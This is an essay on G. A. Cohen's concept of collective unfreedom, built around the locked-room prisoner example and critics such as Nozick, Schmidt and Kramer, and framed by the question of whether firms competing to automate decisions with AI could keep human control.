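# Collective unfreedom and competition to automate: when each firm could refuse but not all could

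## The question and its basic terms

Collective unfreedom is the condition of a group whose members cannot all do something, even if each of them could do it alone. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described it in 1983 in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom". He granted that a worker could leave the working class, for instance by opening a shop. But he held that the class was unfree because there were far fewer ways out than workers, as Jonathan Wolff recounts in his memoir *Gerald Allan Cohen* (2011). Firms and states that compete by handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) may be in a similar position. Perhaps each could keep people in charge, but not all of them could do so together. Or the reverse may be true, and keeping people in charge would ruin a firm that did it alone but do little harm if every firm did it.

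Imagine an insurance company whose managers would prefer that people decide which disputed claims to pay. Their rivals have given these decisions to an AI system that settles in minutes what took an adjuster several days, and have used the savings to lower premiums. The managers say that they regret having to do the same, but that competition leaves them no choice.

They could mean that this company cannot keep its adjusters in charge while its rivals carry on as they are. They could also mean that insurers cannot all keep people in charge, perhaps because some newcomer would always undercut them. And they surely intend the remark as an excuse, since we do not ordinarily blame people for what they could not help. The remark therefore raises three questions: whether this firm could refuse, whether all firms could refuse, and whom we may blame if they do not. Answering one does not answer the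 others. In Cohen's example of a locked room, any one prisoner can leave, but not all of them can. A firm that could have refused may still have some excuse for not doing so, and a firm that cannot refuse today may have spent the previous year helping to create that situation.

### Refusing automation and human control

Here, a firm refuses automation when it keeps humans in charge of decisions or work that a competitor hands to AI. An insurer that has people choose its chairman is therefore not refusing automation if every other insurer does the same. A firm can refuse automation of one decision and still use AI for other work. For example, an insurer may let software read the medical reports, estimate the damage and draft the letter, but have a person decide whether to pay when a competitor leaves that decision to AI.

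Human control means that people make the decisions that matter or can overrule them, and have the knowledge and time to do so. A person's signature at the end of the process is not enough. Suppose the insurer keeps one adjuster, who has to approve six hundred recommendations in an eight-hour day and sees only a score for each. She has the authority to overrule the system, but with forty-eight seconds per claim and no information beyond the score, she would be guessing if she did. The company could truthfully announce that a human approves every claim even though it had automated the decision. People may disagree about which decisions matter. For example, few would object to software choosing the order in which claims reach the adjuster, but more would if they knew that claims at the bottom of the pile tend to lapse.

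Firms can also automate to different degrees. A firm might hand over a single task, such as sorting the post, a whole class of decisions, such as those on disputed claims, or the running of a department, including the choice of which cases get a second look. At the far end, AI systems would set prices, hire staff, move capital and decide what to automate next, while the directors approved plans they could no longer understand. Armies have a similar range, from software that schedules lorry maintenance to systems that select targets or direct a campaign. Managers who say they could not refuse to automate may be right about one point on this range and wrong about another, so the claim needs to specify what they could not refuse to automate, and how far.

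### Being free and being forced

Freedom here means ability. A person, or a firm acting through its managers, is individually free to do something if they can do it by trying, given what the others are actually doing. When we ask whether our insurer could keep its adjusters in charge, we therefore assume that the other insurers have installed their systems and reduced their premiums. The question of whether all insurers could do so instead concerns a situation in which every company keeps its adjusters at the same time.

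Ability is also different from legal permission. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen observed that the law does not require any class of people to work for others, so everyone is entitled to work for no one. But most people lack the means to use this entitlement, and he thought it reasonable to say that they are forced to work for some person or group, though for none in particular. Similarly, no statute orders the insurer to automate, but we can infer very little from this about what it is able to do.

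On Cohen's account, as Wolff summarises it, a person who is forced to do something may have other options, but none that is acceptable or reasonable. The usual example is the worker who is "free to starve". Nobody drags her to the factory, and no court will punish her if she turns down every job on offer, but she will go hungry. Having an alternative to taking a job does not show that she is not forced to take one. A traveller who meets a robber with a pistol also has an alternative to handing over his purse, which is to be shot. If having any alternative meant that a person was not forced, practically nobody would ever be forced to do anything, except by being physically moved.

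It follows that someone can be both free to do a thing and forced to do it. In fact, she must be able to do it, since nobody can be forced to do what she is unable to do. *G. A. Cohen's Vision of Socialism*, an essay in *The Journal of Ethics*, points out that if being forced is itself a form of unfreedom, as Cohen maintained, then some forms of unfreedom require freedom. This sounds odd until we specify what the person is free to do. The worker is able to take the job or refuse it, but she is forced to take it because refusing would leave her much worse off than we could reasonably ask her to accept.

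Asking whether the insurer could refuse to automate therefore raises two questions. Would it succeed in keeping its adjusters in charge if it tried, and would the result be acceptable? A smaller dividend is plainly different from insolvency. Hunger can make a worker's alternative unacceptable, but a firm cannot go hungry, so the worker's test of acceptability cannot simply be applied to firms.

### Marx and the sale of labour power

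Cohen (1941–2009) came to these definitions as a Marxist. He grew up in Montreal in a Jewish communist family, and from 1961 he studied at Oxford, where Gilbert Ryle trained him thoroughly in analytical philosophy, which emphasises rigour and fine distinctions. His first book, *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), tried to state and defend Marx's theory in a way that would satisfy analytical philosophers, some of whom had said that this could not be done. The approach became known as analytical Marxism. Its practitioners defended Marxist claims with analytical philosophy, formal economics and social science, tools that others had used to attack them. From 1979 Cohen met regularly with scholars who shared the approach, including Jon Elster and John Roemer, in what they called the Non-Bullshit Marxism Group and later the September Group. According to Wolff, the members' loyalty to Marxist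 themes typically outlasted their loyalty to Marx. In the 1980s Cohen was especially concerned with how workers could be unfree in an economy that has free choice at its centre.

The claim that he set out to make exact comes from Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867). By labour power Marx meant all the mental and physical capabilities that a person uses in producing anything useful. He asked what must be true for an employer to find this capacity for sale. The worker must own it, and so own himself, and he must sell it only for a limited period, because a man who sold it once and for all would make himself a slave. Buyer and seller therefore meet as legal equals. But the worker must also have nothing else to sell. Anyone who wants to live by selling boots needs leather, tools, and enough food to last until a customer pays for the boots. A man who lacks these can sell only his capacity to make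 boots, to somebody who owns the leather. Marx called such a labourer "free in the double sense": he is free to dispose of his own labour power, and he is without everything he would need to use it himself.

So the worker enters the same transaction both legally free and without alternatives. Cohen quoted with approval another remark of Marx's, reproduced in *G. A. Cohen's Vision of Socialism*, that the hours a labourer is free to sell are also hours he is forced to sell. On this view, the worker's situation forces him to sell, and no individual employer has to threaten him. Marx insisted that nature had not produced this situation. He thought a long history of economic upheavals had left some people owning money and goods while others owned only their capacity to work.

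The insurer's complaint has the same form. Its managers point to the state of the market, which results from many other people's choices, and cannot name anyone who gave them an order.

### Nozick's objection

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people can act voluntarily even when other people's choices have limited their alternatives. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state and nearly unlimited private property, and Cohen interrupted his work on Marx to answer it. Nozick held that whether an action is voluntary depends on what limits the person's alternatives. An action is voluntary if nature limits them, so he walks voluntarily even though he would rather fly unaided. If other people limit them, the action is non-voluntary only if those people had no right to do what they did.

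Nozick argued for this with an example about marriage. Twenty-six women and twenty-six men all want to marry, and everyone agrees on how desirable each member of the other sex is, from A down to Z. The top two choose each other. The next two would each have preferred one of the top two, but since they are taken, they marry each other, and so on down the line. The last two, Z and Z', can marry each other or stay single, though each would prefer any of the other twenty-five. Nozick said they still marry voluntarily, because everybody above them only did what they had a right to do. He said the same of a worker, also called Z, who must work or starve because everyone else's actions have left him no other option. This Z also chooses voluntarily, provided that A through Y each acted voluntarily and within their rights.

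Nozick's argument about suitors would apply to insurers as follows. Company A automates its claims handling, as it is entitled to do, and cuts its premiums. B loses customers and does the same, and C follows B. Eventually Z must either automate or close. By Nozick's criterion, Z automates voluntarily, even if it is close to bankruptcy, as long as none of the companies before it violated anyone's rights.

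In these pages Nozick uses the word "voluntary", while Cohen uses "forced". Still, we do not normally say that a person signed a paper voluntarily and was forced to sign it, and in his 1983 article Cohen took Nozick to be denying that the worker is forced. On this reading, a lack of acceptable alternatives counts as force only when someone's injustice helps to explain it. Cohen called this a moralised account of force, because we must settle who acted wrongly before we can tell who was forced. He argued that the account is false because it absurdly implies that a criminal justly sent to prison is not forced to be there, since the judge and the warders are acting within their rights.

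A defender of Nozick might reply that the prisoner makes no choice at all, whereas the criterion concerns people who choose among bad alternatives. This does not help much, because the same problem arises when the person has a choice. Suppose a police officer lawfully points a gun at a bank robber and tells him to drop the money, and he drops it. The robber had a choice and the officer had every right to act as she did, yet anyone describing the scene would say that she forced him to drop it. Similarly, a family that leaves its house because the river has reached the stairs was forced to leave, though no one had wronged them. Even Nozick used the word in this ordinary way earlier in the same chapter, where he wrote of subordinates whose position forces them to face facts about themselves.

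He could still make a narrower claim about grievances. The worker Z may have no complaint against A through Y, and Z's contract may bind him like any other. Both could be true even if Z was forced to sign it. For the insurers, the matching claim would be that the last company to automate cannot accuse the earlier ones of wronging it. That claim is about blame and has to be judged on its own merits.

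There is also a methodological reason to leave right and wrong out of the definition. Wolff reports a related criticism that Cohen made of Nozick's idea of liberty. If being free just means being free to do what one has a right to do, nobody can defend private property on the ground that it protects freedom, because the definition already assumes a view about who rightly owns what. A moralised definition of force would cause the same problem here. We would have to decide whether the insurer's rivals have a right to automate before we could say whether competition forces the insurer to do so, and we would then have settled the question of blame before looking at the market. In the plain sense, a firm is forced to automate if it has no acceptable alternative, whether or not anybody has done wrong. Its rivals can therefore force it to automate while acting within their rights, much as the officer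 forced the robber.

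## Cohen's argument: each prisoner can leave, but not all

An obvious objection to Marx's claim that workers are forced to sell their labour power is that some of them stop doing so. Cohen took this objection seriously, and in his 1983 paper he pointed to immigrants in Britain who arrived owning no more than most workers and became shopkeepers, often by working very long hours. If they could do it, it is hard to see how other workers who started with as much, and never tried, were forced to go on selling their labour power.

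Cohen thought a Marxist would miss the point of Marx's claim by replying that the shopkeeper was still forced to sell her labour power while she was a worker. Marx meant that workers have to go on selling their labour power for a considerable time. A worker who could stop within a few years is not forced in that sense, though she may well be forced on a given day to work that day, since nobody can open a shop overnight.

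A more promising reply is that only a few workers can get out, because capitalism needs most of them to remain employees. Cohen agreed that there were few ways out, but denied that the workers who stayed were therefore forced to stay. He explained why with a story about prisoners.

### The locked room

A gaoler has put ten people in a room whose only exit is a heavy locked door. The only key, also heavy, lies nearer to some of them than to others. Anyone who carries it to the door can get out. But the gaoler has fitted photoelectric devices that let the door open just far enough for one person to leave. The door then closes, and nobody inside can open it again.

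Cohen added that nobody tries to leave, and suggested several possible reasons. The room may be comfortable, or it may be unpleasant but the prisoners may be too lazy to leave it. Or they may all be so timid that each expects the others to take the key from her, though none would dare. The argument holds whichever reason is right, as long as nobody would interfere with a prisoner who went for the key.

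Anna is one of the ten prisoners. None of the other nine is going to reach for the key, and none would stop her from taking it. If she tried to leave, she would succeed, so she is free to leave and nobody is forcing her to stay. The same is true of each of the others. Each of the ten is therefore free to leave, even though at least nine will stay whatever happens, and in fact all ten do.

A single exit can make each of ten people free to leave because, as with the insurer, we ask about one prisoner at a time while the others carry on as they are. When we ask whether Anna could leave, we assume that Ben stays where he is, and vice versa. So although each could leave, it does not follow that they could leave together.

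Each prisoner's freedom therefore depends on the others not using theirs. If Ben walked out, Anna would lose her freedom to leave, even though she would be no weaker than before and nobody would have touched her. Andreas Schmidt points out in *Does collective unfreedom matter?* that the dependence works both ways. Anna could shut the others in by leaving, which might give her a moral reason to stay. The others could also shut her in, which would give her reason to worry even if she had no scruples about leaving them behind.

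Schmidt compares Cohen's room with a prison that everyone can leave, one after another. Suppose that each holds ten people and nobody leaves either one. Each person is free to walk out, yet it seems odd to say that the two groups are equally free. In the second prison, Anna can put off her decision until next week without worrying about what Ben does in the meantime, but if she waits in Cohen's room, the door may close for good before she decides.

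Cohen also described a room with two doors and two keys. One of the ten tries to get out and succeeds, while the rest behave as before. At least eight people must remain, but each of the nine still in the room is free to leave by the other door. The argument therefore holds even when someone leaves, as long as there is still an exit that nobody is trying to use and that anyone could use without being stopped.

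### More exits than people trying to leave

Cohen thought that British workers were in a similar position to the nine. Some were trying to leave the working class and some of those succeeded, but there were still openings that nobody was trying to take. He drew two conclusions, in arguments that he numbered 7 and 8:

- **Argument 7.** The ways out of the British proletariat outnumber the workers who are trying to get out. Therefore British workers are individually free to leave the proletariat.
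- **Argument 8.** The ways out of the British proletariat are very few, and the workers in it are very many. Therefore British workers are collectively unfree to leave the proletariat.

Some invented figures show how both premises can be true. Suppose that a town has 10,000 workers and could support 300 new small businesses over the next few years. Only 100 workers are trying to start one, which leaves 200 openings, so any one of the other 9,900 could take one if she tried. But at most 300 of the 10,000 workers, or 3 per cent, could all start businesses in that time. Both arguments use the same number of exits, but argument 7 compares it with the number of people trying to leave, while argument 8 compares it with the number of people in the class.

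The premise of argument 7 is that there are more exits than people trying to leave. An equal number would not be enough, because if 300 workers were already trying to fill the 300 openings, one more would make 301, and somebody would have to fail. If 400 were trying, at least 100 would fail however hard they worked. Argument 7 therefore depends on most workers not trying to leave.

Cohen gave several reasons to think the exits were not crowded. Leaving is hard, and many people would rather not work the hours it takes. People who grew up as workers may find it difficult to imagine being anything else. Some do not want to become employers, because they would have to treat others as their own employers treated them.

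Cohen argued that workers' economic position does not force them individually to sell their labour power, because so few want to leave the working class that there is room for any one who does. It may seem strange that workers' attitudes should affect whether they are forced, since Marx had located the force in their economic position. Cohen replied that if their position really forced them, it would do so whatever they wanted. He granted that capitalism needs many workers, but it does not need any particular person to be one of them.

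The philosopher George Brenkert challenged this reasoning in "Cohen on Proletarian Unfreedom". Cohen restated argument 7 and defended it against Brenkert in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985).

In the original paper, Cohen considered the objection that many workers would make poor shopkeepers because they may not be shrewd enough about money or good enough with customers. Cohen answered by distinguishing freedom from capacity. The best swimmer in the world, if she is in jail, has the capacity to swim the English Channel but is not free to, whereas Cohen was free to swim it but lacked the capacity. Similarly, a worker who is bad at business might be free to open a shop even though she would soon go bankrupt.

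This notion of freedom is narrower than the previous section's, on which a person is free to do something only if she would succeed by trying. Schmidt notes that Cohen himself argued elsewhere that freedom requires an actual capacity. Schmidt adds that the locked-room example works on either view. The choice between these views matters more for argument 7. If freedom requires capacity, the argument shows only that workers who could run a business are free to leave, and we would need to know how many there are.

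Even on the narrower notion, an incapacity can make a person unfree if other people caused it. Suppose the gaoler had starved the ten prisoners until none of them could lift the key. They would not be free to leave, even though the key was there and unguarded. A Marxist could therefore defeat argument 7 by showing that capitalism itself makes workers incapable of doing anything but working for others. A critic could also object that opening a shop is too risky to be an acceptable alternative to a job. That objection concerns what counts as being forced, and it could succeed even if there were plenty of exits.

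### Why the two arguments are consistent

Cohen expected readers on the right to welcome argument 7 and object to argument 8, and readers on the left to do the opposite. He accepted both arguments. In medieval scholastic terms, workers are free to leave *in sensu diviso* (taken separately) but not *in sensu composito* (taken together). A traditional example is a man sitting in a chair, who can stand up but cannot be standing and sitting at once.

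Jon Elster, another of the analytical Marxists, connected the two camps' mistakes with a pair of fallacies. The fallacy of composition is to infer that what is true of each member of a group is true of all of them together. For example, it is a fallacy of composition to argue that since any worker could open a shop, all of them could. The fallacy of division is the reverse inference, from the whole to its members, as when someone argues that since the workers could not all leave, each of those who remain must have been unable to. In the locked room, Anna and each of the others can leave, but all ten cannot, because the door opens only once. It also doesn't follow from the fact that nine must stay that Anna was unable to leave.

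Hillel Steiner, who belonged to the same circle, raised a worry about the period the arguments cover. A door in a prison opens once, but openings for small businesses keep appearing as shopkeepers retire and towns grow. Over a single week there might be fewer openings than workers looking for one, which would make the premise of argument 7 false. Over a century there might be enough for every worker, and then the premise of argument 8 would be false. If argument 7 were true only over long periods and argument 8 only over short ones, we could not assert both of the same workers at the same time.

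Cohen answered that there is a reasonable period, such as five years, over which both premises are true. Five years is long enough for a determined worker to save some money and find a shop, but far too short for the whole working class to do so. This seems to me a sufficient answer for Britain in 1983, although it rests on facts about the economy that could have been different. In a country with very few workers and many vacant shops, argument 8 might fail even over five years.

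### The definition and its measure

On Cohen's definition, a group is collectively unfree to do something if its members cannot all do it. This unfreedom comes in degrees, which we measure by dividing the largest number of members who could do the thing together by the size of the group. The smaller the result, the greater the collective unfreedom.

In the room with one key, at most one person out of ten can leave, so the ratio is 1/10. With two doors and two keys it is 2/10, or 1/5, and the prisoners are collectively less unfree. We can also follow what happens as people leave:

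| Situation | People in the room | Most who can still leave | Ratio | How many are individually free to leave, if nobody else tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key, nobody has left | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| One key, one has left | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two keys, nobody has left | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Two keys, one has left | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Two keys, two have left | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All can leave in turn, nobody has left | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |

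When the first prisoner leaves the two-key room, the others are all still free to leave, but their ratio falls from 0.20 to about 0.11. When the second leaves, the other eight all lose that freedom at once. Someone who checked only whether each prisoner was free to leave would have noticed no change until then.

If the ratio is zero, nobody can leave, so the prisoners can do no more singly than they can together. Cohen was most interested in cases where more people can do something individually than can do it together. He also said that collective unfreedom matters more when the action is more important, and the ratio does not measure that importance. A hotel coach with one seat for every ten guests has the same ratio as the locked room, but a guest who doesn't get a seat loses much less than a prisoner who stays locked in.

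Cohen then asked when a particular person shares in a collective unfreedom. Roughly, she does so if she would lose her own freedom once enough of the others had used theirs. More exactly, she must belong to a set of *n* people that meets two conditions:

1. No more than *m* of them can do the thing together, where *m* is smaller than *n*.
2. Whichever *m* of them did it, the rest would then be unfree to do it.

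With ten prisoners and one key, *n* is 10 and *m* is 1. Any one prisoner can leave, but the other nine would then be shut in. With two keys, *m* is 2, and once any two had left, the other eight would be shut in.

The word "whichever" in the second condition requires that no member has a place reserved for her. Without it, the second condition would simply follow from the first, since if no more than *m* people can leave, nobody else can once *m* have left. Suppose an eleventh person is in the one-key room and has a private door to which only she has the key. At most two of the eleven can leave, so the first condition is met. But she would have to be one of the two, and nothing the other ten did could take away her way out, so she does not share in their unfreedom.

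### Collective unfreedom and group unfreedom

Cohen used "collective unfreedom" to describe limits on what individual people can do as members of a group. He distinguished it from group unfreedom, which is the lack of freedom of a group, such as the working class, to do something as a single agent, even though the phrase "collective unfreedom" suggests that second meaning.

A group acting as one agent may be free to do something that none of its members could do alone. If Marxists were right that the working class could overthrow capitalism, the class had that freedom as a group, but no individual worker had it. The workers could still be collectively unfree to become shopkeepers, because the ability to overthrow capitalism does not increase the number of vacant shops.

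Suppose the prisoners' room contains an iron bench that takes four people to lift. Four of them can lift it together, but they are still just as collectively unfree to leave, because lifting the bench will not get a second person through the door. If they could use it to break the door down, all ten could leave, but that would be because each of them then had a way out.

An individual can also be free to do something with other people. Schmidt gives the example of Tim, who is in a formation ice-skating team. The freedom to skate in formation belongs to Tim, even though he can exercise it only with the others. If they stayed at home, he would still be free to skate alone, but not in formation.

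Tim and Anna both depend on other people, but in opposite ways. Tim can skate in formation only if the others do so too, and more skaters help him, at least until the ice is full. Anna can leave the room only if no one else does. Calling each person's freedom "conditional on the others" would miss this difference.

Schmidt mentions the view that we should call a collective free or unfree only if it can make decisions, as a company or a club can. The ten prisoners have no chairman or voting procedure, so on this view they could not be unfree as a group. That may be right about group unfreedom, but Cohen's definition requires only that the prisoners cannot all leave, which would be true even if they had never spoken to one another.

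### Solidarity among the prisoners

This does not yet explain why the prisoners should mind, since each of them can leave and so far none has wanted to. Cohen's answer was to suppose that they do want to leave, but stay out of solidarity. The earlier explanations for their staying (comfort, laziness and timidity) all concerned what each prisoner wanted or feared for herself. But people who suffer together sometimes care about one another, and in this version none of the prisoners would be satisfied with an escape that left the others behind.

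Each prisoner is still free to leave. If Anna took the key, the others might despise her, but they would not stop her. Now suppose all ten send the gaoler a message demanding their freedom. He could hardly reply that they already have it. Any one of them could walk out, but they are asking for all of them to be able to leave, which he has made impossible.

Cohen then argued that the prisoners' solidarity could not have created their collective unfreedom, because it is a response to that unfreedom. They object to the fact that the door would open only once, which would be true whether or not they were fond of one another. So the same unfreedom must have existed when they were merely lazy or comfortable. Solidarity gives them a reason to complain about it and helps us notice it.

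I think this shows that the restriction exists regardless of how the prisoners feel, but it is less clear that it shows how much the restriction matters. Imagine ten diners who each refuse the last portion of trout because they want everyone at the table to have some. Their friendship did not cause the shortage either, and the waiter could not truthfully tell them that they can all have trout, but we would not think they had lost much. The prisoners' demand is stronger because being locked up is a serious matter, and their solidarity does not show that.

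Cohen believed that some workers felt as these prisoners do. He cited a remark attributed to the American socialist Eugene Debs that he wanted to rise with the working class, not above it. A worker who thinks like Debs may turn down a chance to open a shop because it would not help her coworkers. Schmidt notes that Cohen used this point against people who say workers are responsible for their position because any of them could have got out by working hard. Even if that is true of each worker, they can still complain that they could not all have done it.

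## Whether collective unfreedom is a loss of freedom

Some of Cohen's critics accept that workers could not all leave their class, but deny that this makes them unfree. They may say that nobody imposed the shortage of exits, that such shortages are too common to matter, or that only individuals can be free and each worker is free. Other critics doubt that each worker is free to leave.

### The cave

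Suppose ten miners are in a natural cave, and the only way out is a hole that will let one of them through before it collapses. They have the same chances as the prisoners in the locked room, but no gaoler arranged their situation. A critic might say that the miners are unable, but not unfree, to leave, because only people can make people unfree. On that view, if nobody decided how many small shops Britain would support, workers too would be merely unable to leave their class together.

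Ehring (1989), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, lists four replies that Cohen gave to this objection:

1. People can be forced to do something even if no human being forces them.
2. If somebody must do the forcing, the workers who leave can do it, because they use up the exits and so shut in those who fail to get out.
3. Capitalists also do some of the forcing when they enforce their property rights.
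4. Even if the workers are not unfree, they have a collective disability that we should regret.

It is hard to deny that the miners are forced to stay in the cave, just as a flood can force a family out of its house. But a critic could accept this and still reserve the word "unfree" for people constrained by other people.

The claim that escaping workers shut the others in does not apply to Cohen's story, because nobody in it tries to leave. If two miners race for the hole and one gets through, he has kept the other in. In Cohen's story, we can say only that if enough people tried to leave, some would fail because others had succeeded.

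Cohen's point about property fits workers better than miners. If a worker moved her workbench into somebody's empty warehouse, the owner and then the police would soon confront her. NYU's lecture notes on "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" explain that, for Cohen, the structure of capitalism rests on economic powers that particular people hold, and that sustaining it takes a great deal of human action, especially by the state. The critic could answer that the police keep the worker out of the warehouse but did not decide how many customers the town has. Cohen's fourth reply avoids this dispute because it does not depend on the word "unfree". If we agreed to call the miners unable rather than unfree, we would have just as much reason to dig them out.

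A critic could also say that workers can leave together by forming cooperatives. Cohen agreed that capitalism allows cooperatives. But according to NYU's notes, he thought they were not a realistic means of mass escape, because they need outside finance that few investors will risk and because capitalists see them as a threat.

### Telephones, coaches and bus conductors

The philosopher John Gray thinks capitalist institutions best promote freedom. In *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (1988), he pointed out that subscribers to a telephone system cannot all use it at once, yet we do not usually say the system makes them unfree.

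Besides the hotel coach, Cohen considered London's limited number of jobs for bus conductors. In the coach example, suppose the hotel has a hundred guests, the coach has forty seats, and thirty guests want to go. Each guest is free to go, since there are ten seats to spare. But if all hundred tried, sixty would have to stay behind, so the guests are collectively unfree by Cohen's definition, with a ratio of seats to guests of 0.4.

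Cohen did not think this counted against his definition. Gray notes that Cohen quoted with approval Elster's remark that such structures "pervade social life". Cohen relied on his point that some actions matter more than others. He thought the workers' unfreedom was serious because it keeps them under an employer's orders.

Besides the importance of the action, we need to know what happens to the people who are left out, and for how long. Few jobs are more important than a surgeon's, yet nobody pities the British for being collectively unfree to become surgeons. Most people who do not become surgeons find other work they can live with. A telephone call can save a life, but subscribers who cannot all call at noon can all call at some time during the day, which is usually good enough. Guests who miss the coach can spend the afternoon by the pool. The prisoners are worse off, because those who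 do not get through the door stay in the room for good.

NYU's notes restate the triviality objection using places at Harvard, which cannot admit every qualified applicant. The notes' reply is that those who miss out can still go to Princeton or Yale. This shows that they have good alternatives, not that a place at Harvard is unimportant. On Cohen's view, most workers have no such alternatives.

Cohen also argued that collective unfreedom matters because it produces individual unfreedom once enough people act. When the fortieth guest takes the last seat on the coach, each of the other sixty becomes unfree to go.

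Cohen denied that capitalists are in the same position as workers, even though there may not be enough jobs for all capitalists to become workers. He argued that there are more openings for capitalists who want to be workers than for workers who want to be capitalists, and that most workers would gladly change places while most capitalists would not. A capitalist can also leave his class without finding a job, by giving his money away.

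### Whether only individuals can be free

In *Does collective unfreedom matter?* Schmidt defends what he calls Individualism, the view that a group's freedom is the sum of its members' freedom. To judge whether capitalism is freer than socialism, for instance, we would estimate how free each person is under each system and combine the estimates. Most philosophers of freedom assume something like this without arguing for it.

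Cohen's prisoners present a puzzle for Individualism. Schmidt calls the locked room Prison and the prison that everybody can leave in turn Prison\*. If nobody leaves either one, adding up the prisoners' freedoms gives about the same total for both, so Individualism seems unable to account for the difference between them. We would have to give up Individualism to say that collective unfreedom lowers the total in Prison. Schmidt argues instead that each prisoner, considered alone, is less free in Prison than in Prison\*.

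He keeps Individualism for several reasons. It is simpler than the alternatives. Freedom is valuable mainly because it is good for individuals, who need it to pursue their plans and to change them when their tastes change. Liberals such as Isaiah Berlin have also feared that governments will restrict people in the name of a larger group's freedom.

Schmidt calls his remaining reason the Selection Problem. A worker belongs to a class, but she may also belong to a church, the community of hip-hop fans, and the group of people who share her surname. If the unfreedom of groups counts in addition to that of their members, we need a rule for which groups to include, and he finds it hard to see what that rule would be. Individualism gives a simple rule, which is to count what a group can do only if this is also a freedom for individual people, as formation skating is for Tim.

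Cohen can avoid part of this problem, since his ratio already counts individuals and he doesn't have to claim that the working class has any freedom of its own. He would still have to explain why we should care about the ratio for workers and not the one for people called Smith. Presumably the answer is that workers who cannot leave have to live under an employer's orders, whereas being called Smith has little effect on a person's life.

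Schmidt's argument about the prisoners has five steps:

1. Other things being equal, a person subject to dominating power is less free than she would otherwise be.
2. The prisoners are subject to dominating power in Prison but not in Prison\*.
3. So each prisoner is less free in Prison than in Prison\*.
4. The freedom of a group is the combined freedom of its members.
5. So there is less freedom in Prison than in Prison\*.

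The idea of dominating power comes from the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known contemporary defender is Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, one person dominates another to the extent that she has a power to interfere in the other's choices that the other does not control, even if she never uses it. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because his master could stop him at any time.

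A power is harmless if the person subject to it controls it. A friend who can come to Anna's house does not dominate her, because Anna can refuse to open the door, ask the friend to go home, or call the police if she breaks in. Anna has much less control over Ben in the locked room. He can take away nearly all her freedom by walking out. She can prevent this only by leaving first, and once he has gone she can neither reverse it nor make him answer for it.

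Schmidt thinks this gives Anna little real control, since she would have to imprison nine other people. He compares her with Maria, who could stop a man from humiliating her in public only by shooting him. Maria does not consent to the humiliation just because she does not shoot. On Schmidt's view, two people can dominate each other, so Ben could dominate Anna even though she could do to him whatever he could do to her.

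This account also answers Gray. One telephone subscriber can hardly prevent another from calling, because that would take a great many subscribers calling at once, and they are unlikely to organise themselves to do so. And the telephone lets every subscriber do more things without depending on anyone's goodwill. Schmidt contrasts his account with one on which a person is free to do something only if doing it would not take away others' freedom to do it. That second account would explain why the prisoners are unfree, but it would imply that the telephone subscribers are unfree too.

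According to Schmidt, Pettit holds that a person is not dominated when her freedom depends merely on what several others want for unrelated reasons. On this view, Ben might not dominate Anna if he wants to leave only to get some fresh air. Schmidt is somewhat sceptical of the distinction between this kind of dependence and domination, and says that in the locked room Anna depends on the others in both ways. He is surely right about that, since Ben could also leave out of spite.

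More seriously, domination does not explain collective unfreedom in large groups. A hall might hold a million people and have a thousand exits, each of which closes after letting one person out. The ratio would be 0.001, far worse than in the locked room, but one person leaving would not shut anyone else in. The people in the hall are like the telephone subscribers, except that most of them would be stuck for good if they all tried to go. Schmidt grants that his account of the prisoners does not apply to workers. A worker who leaves her class does not usually take away the freedom of the rest, and capitalists seem to dominate her more than other workers do. For workers, he therefore writes about the power of employers, and of the university admissions officers and scholarship foundations a worker depends on to move up.

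### Kramer's and Carter's measures

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer measure freedom by which options a person can use together, and they do not treat unused power as a loss of freedom in itself. A gunman who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep her money and free to stay alive, but she can no longer do both, so she has less freedom overall.

Carter measures a person's freedom only by the quantity of her options, giving more weight to those she is more likely to have. As Schmidt explains, this helps to show why workers are less free than the bourgeoisie. A worker who wants to leave her class usually has to work very hard and live frugally, which rules out many other things she could have done. She is also less likely to succeed than a member of the bourgeoisie is to remain one. But Carter's measure does not distinguish Prison from Prison\*. We have assumed that nobody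 leaves, so the chance of being shut in is zero in both.

Kramer considers the quality of options as well as their quantity, and holds that an option is worth more if a person can take it without making others drastically worse off. On this view, Anna is less free in Prison, where she can leave only by trapping the others, than in Prison\*, where she can leave without trapping anybody.

Schmidt tests Kramer's view on a case he calls Just Sentence. Nine of ten prisoners are convicted felons and the tenth is innocent. If anyone leaves, any felons who remain will serve exactly the sentences they deserve, but the innocent prisoner, if she remains, will stay in prison for life. She has to wait two hours before she may leave. The felons may leave at any time, but none of them does.

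If the innocent prisoner left after two hours, she would wrong nobody, because the felons would get only what they deserved. Kramer therefore cannot say that her option of leaving is worth less than it would be in Prison\*. Yet for two hours, nine other people can take away her freedom for life. Schmidt concludes that Kramer's account includes what a prisoner would do to the others by leaving but omits what they could do to her.

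The case works well against Kramer, but Carter could reply that the innocent prisoner is safe only because Schmidt has stipulated that no felon leaves. With real felons, one of them might walk out, and on Carter's measure that chance would count as a loss of freedom. Schmidt answers that domination can be severe even when interference is unlikely, which is true of the slave with the kind master. But if the felons are likely to leave, Carter and Schmidt can agree that the prisoner is less free, though for different reasons.

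### Hindriks on organised bodies

Frank Hindriks objects to Cohen on different grounds. Schmidt reports that, for Hindriks, only groups that can make decisions can be free or unfree. Vassilicos (2020), in *The Freedom(s) within Collective Agency*, adds that Hindriks takes a group's freedom to be independent of its members' freedom. For example, a company might be free to buy a rival even if none of its directors could buy it personally. If a court forbade the purchase, the company would be unfree to make it even if each director could still do everything she could do before.

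This is plausible for companies, but it does not answer the prisoners' complaint. If they elected a committee to speak for them, they would have a way of making decisions, and Hindriks could perhaps call them unfree as a group. But the door would still open only once, and it would be strange to say that they had no complaint about that before the election.

### Whether each worker is free to leave

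Brenkert and Ehring criticised Cohen's other claim, that each worker is individually free. Cohen defended against Brenkert the inference that each worker is free because there are spare exits. This inference also requires that each worker could reach at least one of the exits. Suppose that two hundred openings for small businesses are vacant, but banks will lend the necessary money only to homeowners. A worker who rents her home cannot take any of the openings, no matter how many there are. Cohen included the required premise in his story of the locked room, where any of the prisoners could pick up the key.

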